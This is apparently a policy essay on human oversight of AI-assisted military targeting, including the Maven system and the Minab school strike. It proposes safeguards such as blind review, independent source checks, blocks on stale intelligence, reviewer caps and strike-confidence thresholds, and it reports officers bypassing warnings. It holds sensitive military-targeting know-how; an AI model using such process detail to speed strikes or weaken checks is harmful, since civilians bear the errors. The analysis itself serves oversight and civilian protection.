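The word "appropriate" allows very different arrangements. A crew defending a ship against missiles may exercise its judgement once, when it switches on an automatic mode, while staff planning an attack on a building can exercise theirs at every step. That flexibility is sensible because the two groups work in such different circumstances.

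The larger gap is that the directive covers weapons, and Maven is not one. Maven proposes a target, a person approves it, and a separate missile flies to the coordinates. It is hard to see how even perfect compliance with the directive would have prevented the strike on the Minab school. Other law does not fill the gap. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI.

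CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. If the directive's testing requirement came with that status, developers would have to show that target-ranking software works under realistic conditions. Deciding which software qualifies is difficult, since a translation program can also lead to a strike. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) finds that people cannot agree even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

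### The 2026 revision and the "AI-first" strategy

In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating". The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that his examples included drones that hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and space-based interceptors that might have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of its launch. The case for automation is strongest in tasks like these. At the same hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said that the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year, a more than 240-fold increase.

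In the *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), President Trump ordered on 5 June that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter that shorter testing or weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths in allied countries (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026). He also asked how many staff in the autonomous warfare group would work on preventing civilian harm. A revision that only speeds up the approval of new weapons would change nothing for decision-support systems.

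The revision is part of a wider push by the Pentagon, which said in a January memo that it would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". Its older safeguards, six tenets for responsible AI set out in a 2021 memo, do not have the force of a department instruction. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports on a Government Accountability Office survey of officials on ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in service. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the division that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the auditors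 thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

Congress has started to question whether human approval of AI-enabled decisions is enough. Witnesses at a hearing on 16 September said it may not ensure human control, because targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, which may have led to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*). The Center for American Progress calls for binding limits in the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating in November (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

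### Allied and multilateral rules

According to The Cove, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" at international talks on autonomous weapons. The Cove describes the American, British and NATO formulas as closely related because all three rest on the same law of war. An officer with 90 seconds to decide could satisfy or breach any of the three, depending on how an inquiry later interpreted "appropriate".

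Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists several more declarations and criticises them for discussing responsibility only in abstract terms. Attackers must take all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances, but the paper's most practical argument is that a force cannot create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. On that reading, a commander who schedules a thousand planned strikes for one day could not claim that reviewers were too busy to check them. This is an advocacy group's view of the law, though a persuasive one for planned targets.

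The group also wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states meet a list of conditions. That would stop AI from multiplying doubtful target nominations, but analysts would still work from the same old databases, with less help finding what has changed.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A team can protect a reviewer's judgement by asking for it before showing her the software's classification. She gets a recent image without a label and writes down what she thinks the building is and how sure she is. If her answer differs from the software's, someone else examines the case.

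In the aircraft experiments, the West Point cadets answered before they received any advice, and they seldom switched to a wrong answer. Chatbot users could ask for help before they had formed a view, and they followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers. The timing of the advice may explain part of that difference, but the people and the tasks differed too, and neither group of researchers deliberately varied it.

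The method takes several minutes per case. Writing down an answer can also lead people to defend it when the machine's answer is the correct one. The method does not work for searching, because nobody can look at every image before the software does.

Hiding the software's answer from the reviewer could still fail, because she knows the software nominated every site in her queue and can guess the answer. Staff could counter this by planting sites they know to be harmless. Adding 25 planted sites to 100 real nominations would give her a quarter more work, but she could be less sure that the software had nominated any given site. If she rejects 20 of the 25, the force also learns that she catches about 80% of errors of that kind. The software must remove the planted sites before anyone can send them to a weapon.

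### An independent check with separate sources

Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* argues that meaningful oversight is plausible when people have their own inputs, but may be illusory when they rely on the same inputs as the machine. A force could apply this by giving a second analyst the coordinates but not the database entry. The analyst would look at public maps and business listings, ask a regional specialist, and report what he thinks the place is.

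No trial of this arrangement in targeting appears to be public, so the case for it rests on reasoning and past accidents. Civil radio would have helped the Vincennes crew, and public listings would have helped the staff who approved the Minab strike. The main difficulty is staffing, because the second analyst may need more time than the first and has to know the language or the area.

The check fails if sources that look separate have a common origin. A report from an allied service, for example, may be a copy of the American database entry. More data does not guarantee better checking either. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*, the AI system used when American forces nearly boarded the Chinese ship had access to both government signals intelligence and open-source data, and it still led analysts to the wrong conclusion. An enemy can also label a barracks as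 a school on a public map. A public listing should therefore halt a nomination and prompt someone to investigate, but it should not settle what the building is.

### Blocking old entries

Software can show the date and source of each fact behind a nomination, and it can block the nomination from going forward for approval if the evidence is too old. Blocking matters more than showing the dates, because senior officers reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. Palantir later added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, but nobody has published how many errors it has found or missed.

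The software should use the date of the newest evidence that the enemy uses the building, rather than the date of the last review. Otherwise an analyst can renew an entry by opening it and clicking "confirm". Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry, so a "last reviewed" date might have looked reassuringly recent.

The expiry period should depend on the target. An underground missile silo will probably still be a missile silo in five years, but an ordinary building in a town may change hands in a month. A strict block on expired entries will delay strikes on many valid targets at the start of a campaign, when the files are oldest and commanders are most impatient, so commanders will want a way round it. The rules could let a senior officer waive the block for a single target, with a written reason, but if officers waive it for half of the expired entries,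 it will again be only a warning.

### Fewer targets per reviewer

Human Rights Watch wants the speed and scale of any military AI system to stay within the cognitive capacities of its users. A force could do this by sending a reviewer a new target nomination only when she has finished the last one, and by capping how many she handles in a shift. At 30 minutes each, she could review 14 in an eight-hour shift and have an hour left for breaks.

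The evidence for a cap comes from the chatbot experiment in which a 30-second limit made people more likely to follow wrong answers, and from the Israeli testimony about very short checks. Neither shows what the cap should be. A cap also does not ensure that people use the time well, so it works better with a task that fills the time, such as writing down a judgement before seeing the label.

The cap on nominations requires either fewer strikes or more reviewers. Staff may evade it by bundling targets, so that one "nomination" covers a compound with 12 buildings. The cap should therefore count buildings. Commanders will also be tempted to suspend it on the first day of a war, when it would do the most good.

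### Stricter thresholds near civilians

A force can demand more certainty where a mistake would kill more people. Suppose a wrong strike is *k* times as bad as missing a valid target, and *p* is the probability that the target is valid. A strike is then worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *k*(1 − *p*), which means

*p* > *k*/(*k* + 1).

If striking the wrong target is four times as bad as failing to strike a valid one, staff need to be more than 80% sure they have identified the target correctly before they strike. The threshold rises to 95% if a wrong strike is 19 times as bad, and to 99% if it is 99 times as bad. These thresholds apply only to identification. Even a valid target may be unlawful to attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

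The formula is reliable only if the probability put into it is accurate. Of every 100 nominations that software scores at 0.94, about 94 should be valid, and somebody has to check this regularly in the area where the force is fighting. If only 80 are valid, a 90% threshold lets through far more errors than the commander intended.

Israel's reported practice shows that commanders can set such thresholds but can also lower them on days when they don't have enough targets. Lowering them would be harder if only a higher headquarters could do it. The estimate of how many civilians are nearby must also come from a source other than the target's label. Otherwise, a building mislabelled as part of a naval base would get the lenient threshold, even though the strict one was meant to catch that kind of error. Stricter thresholds mean that some valid targets are missed, and they give an enemy who learns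 about them another reason to hide among civilians.

### Authority and time to refuse

Most reviewers can formally reject a target, but what happens after they do matters as much. Members of Israel's targeting directorate said they felt that superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. In a better design, any reviewer could stop a planned strike without having to prove that the target is wrong. A commander who disagreed could overrule the reviewer, but only in writing. If time ran out, the strike would be cancelled. For an incoming missile, it may be right to fire by default.

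The accidents only partly support this measure. A pause doesn't help unless someone has a job to do during it. Captain Rogers held his fire at 20 miles and gained more than a minute, but nobody on the Vincennes used that time to correct the altitude report.

A cautious reviewer may refuse many valid targets. Errors planted among the AI's recommendations are a better guide to a reviewer's judgement than a refusal quota, because they show whether the reviewer refuses the right cases. If a commander set a quota of, say, 5%, reviewers could meet it by rejecting unimportant targets such as sheds.

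### Practising without the software, and with its errors

US Air Force doctrine already calls for training people to plan and fight with poor communications. For a targeting staff, this could mean losing the platform without notice during an exercise and carrying on with radios, local files and a much shorter target list. They could do this for one shift in 20, for example. Ukrainian experience strongly supports such training, as does the study of endoscopists who seemed to lose skill after relying on AI.

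Trump's memorandum addresses the loss of software differently, by requiring agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which troops depend. A contract may restrain a supplier, but it will not stop an adversary from jamming the system. Homeland Security Newswire also expects adversaries to corrupt data with forged documents and synthetic images. Staff notice an outage at once, but corrupted data is harder to spot, so drills should also include false records that look normal. Drills will teach little if staff know the date in advance and print out the target list beforehand.

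Training analysts on the system's known errors addresses the same problem. They would practise on real cases in which the software failed, such as vehicles under snow or a building with an outdated label, and learn the right answer after each one. Berger and colleagues found a link between feedback and better teamwork. The link is uncertain and the evidence comes mostly from civilians, but most of these measures have had nothing as close to a real test.

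General lessons about AI are a weaker substitute for training on a system's specific errors. Under the memorandum, officials had until 3 October to develop a curriculum that covers AI's capabilities and limitations. This may help, but in the nine-country survey, people with a little knowledge of AI deferred to the algorithm most. For training on specific errors, somebody has to collect those errors, which is difficult if officials don't know whether anyone will monitor the system in service. The training also goes out of date when the model changes. Any catalogue of Claude's mistakes lost much of its value when the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven.

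### Records for later audit

A useful record would include the version of the model, the data it used, what the reviewer saw, how long she looked at it and whether she changed her mind. Investigators know that the Iranian airliner was climbing because Aegis made recordings of this kind. Without them, the inquiry would have had only the crew's mistaken memories.

The Pentagon's rules for programmers offer a precedent. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September, developers have had to treat AI-generated code as unverified and record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. A human must review any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. It would be odd to require less for a target nomination. The National Archives has also told agencies to keep AI results they rely on for decisions, according to FedScoop's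 *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

Detailed logs of targeting decisions cost little to store, but they are hard to keep secret and would be valuable to spies. Officers who know their reasons will be recorded may give safe, empty ones. The logs also change nothing if no one reads them or if leaders keep the findings from the people still choosing targets. Audits can reduce repeated errors, but they can't prevent the harm done before an error is found.

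Some of these measures may have been tested in classified studies, and research in medicine or aviation may be relevant to others. The rough assessment below is based on public evidence about targeting and similar tasks.

| Measure | Status | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the answer | Proposed | Aircraft experiments used this order but did not compare it with another |
| Independent check | Proposed | Accidents in which a separate source would have helped |
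| Block on old entries | Proposed; warnings already in use | Officers reportedly bypassed warnings |
| Limit on targets per reviewer | Proposed | Experiment on time pressure with civilians |
| Stricter thresholds near civilians | Thresholds in use, effect on errors unpublished | Testimony about Israeli practice |
| Authority and time to refuse | Authority in use; protected time proposed | Accident inquiries and testimony |
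| Drills in degraded mode | Called for in doctrine, effect on targeting staff unpublished | Ukraine; study of endoscopists |
| Training on known errors | Partly tested outside targeting | Comparison of studies with and without feedback |
| Records for audit | In use for radar and code | Vincennes inquiry |

### Five procedures for a 90-second decision

The Cove's article turns some of these ideas into procedures that a unit could try at its next exercise. It starts from an invented case. At 02:47 a commander receives a recommendation from an ally's AI model with a confidence of 0.94. He has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and his legal officer has 30 seconds to advise him. An allied intelligence cell has watched the target for 16 hours, but the commander has never met its members. The article offers five draft procedures:

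- **Call and response.** The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model and the origin of the data, and the commander repeats each before authorising.
- **Bias flag.** Staff tag a nomination if its training data is suspect, if it comes from a partner or if someone has recently updated the model.
- **Second pair of eyes.** Above a set level of risk to civilians, a second officer must also approve.
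- **Legal script.** The legal officer asks five set questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI" and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.
- **After-action review.** The unit records the model, its confidence, the checks and any flags, and sends the results up to a higher headquarters.

These questions are specific and take little effort to ask, so they are a good place to start. The question about independent evidence is the most valuable, because it is hard for someone who has looked only at the screen to answer "yes" honestly. The question about ten more seconds makes it acceptable for a nervous officer to voice a doubt.

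But five questions in 30 seconds leave six seconds for each question and its answer. The legal officer can do this properly only if he asks most of them during the 16 hours of surveillance and uses the last 30 seconds to find out what has changed. The commander cannot tell from hearing "0.94" whether such scores have been right in the past. The bias flag changes the paperwork and the later review but does not stop the strike. A second officer who sees the same screen adds little. None of the five limits the number of targets.

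The article also suggests that Australia repeat its legal review of a decision-support system whenever someone updates, retrains or replaces the model. States that have joined the relevant treaty must review new weapons and methods of warfare before using them, but it is disputed whether changing the model in a decision-support system requires a new review. A full review of a small update could take longer than the update remains useful, so the rule would need a threshold for which changes require one.

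### One nomination in two processes

In a hypothetical case, the database lists a building on the edge of a port town as a militia's radio post, but a charity has stored food there for the past three years. The strike is due in 48 hours, and the staff have 300 nominations to review that day.

| Step | Machine-centric process | Redesigned process |
|---|---|---|
| Find and rank | Software, seconds | Software, seconds; blocks the entry because the newest evidence of military use is five years old |
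| Identify | One analyst, 90 seconds, sees the image with the label "radio post" | One analyst, 8 minutes, sees recent images without a label and describes a store with people queuing outside |
| Check separately | None | Second analyst, 20 minutes, has no access to the label and finds a charity's address in a public listing |
| Resolve conflicts | None | Target officer, 15 minutes of work, plus a four-hour wait for new images |
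| Choose a weapon | Specialist, 1 minute | Not reached |
| Review law and civilian harm | Lawyer, 1 minute, reads the summary | Lawyer and civilian-harm specialist, 5 minutes each |
| Decide | Commander, 15 seconds, as part of a package of 40 | Target officer refuses, then spends 2 minutes correcting the record and proposing a no-strike entry |
| Total human work | 3 minutes 45 seconds, four people | 55 minutes, five people |
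| Result | Strike on the food store | No strike |

All four people in the machine-centric process did their assigned tasks. The analyst confirmed that the picture showed the building at those coordinates. The lawyer correctly advised that a militia's radio post is a lawful target.

A sound target also takes longer in the redesigned process. There is no conflict to resolve, but the weapons specialist gets 5 minutes and the commander 3, which brings the total to 46 minutes. For 300 sound targets, that is 230 hours of work a day, or about 29 eight-hour shifts, compared with fewer than three in the machine-centric process. A force could reduce this by giving a 15-minute review to targets in open country with fresh evidence. If 200 of the 300 qualified, the work would fall to about 127 hours. The force would have to select these targets by their surroundings and the age of the evidence, because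 the label might be wrong.

If the target is a missile launcher that has just driven into a field, 46 minutes is far too long. A shortened version could still keep the main features. The drone operator takes ten seconds to say what she sees before the software's label appears. A colleague with a different sensor has 30 seconds to confirm or contradict her. The commander spends 20 seconds on the call and response, and the lawyer, who settled the standing questions earlier that day, has 20 seconds to say whether anything has changed. These steps take 80 seconds in total, which leaves almost no time for a disagreement.

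The longer process can also fail. If the charity has no public listing and people queue only at dawn, but all the images were taken at midday, both analysts could make the same mistake. The block would still hold, because neither analyst would have found recent evidence that a militia used the building. A senior officer would have to waive the block and write down why before the building could be struck.
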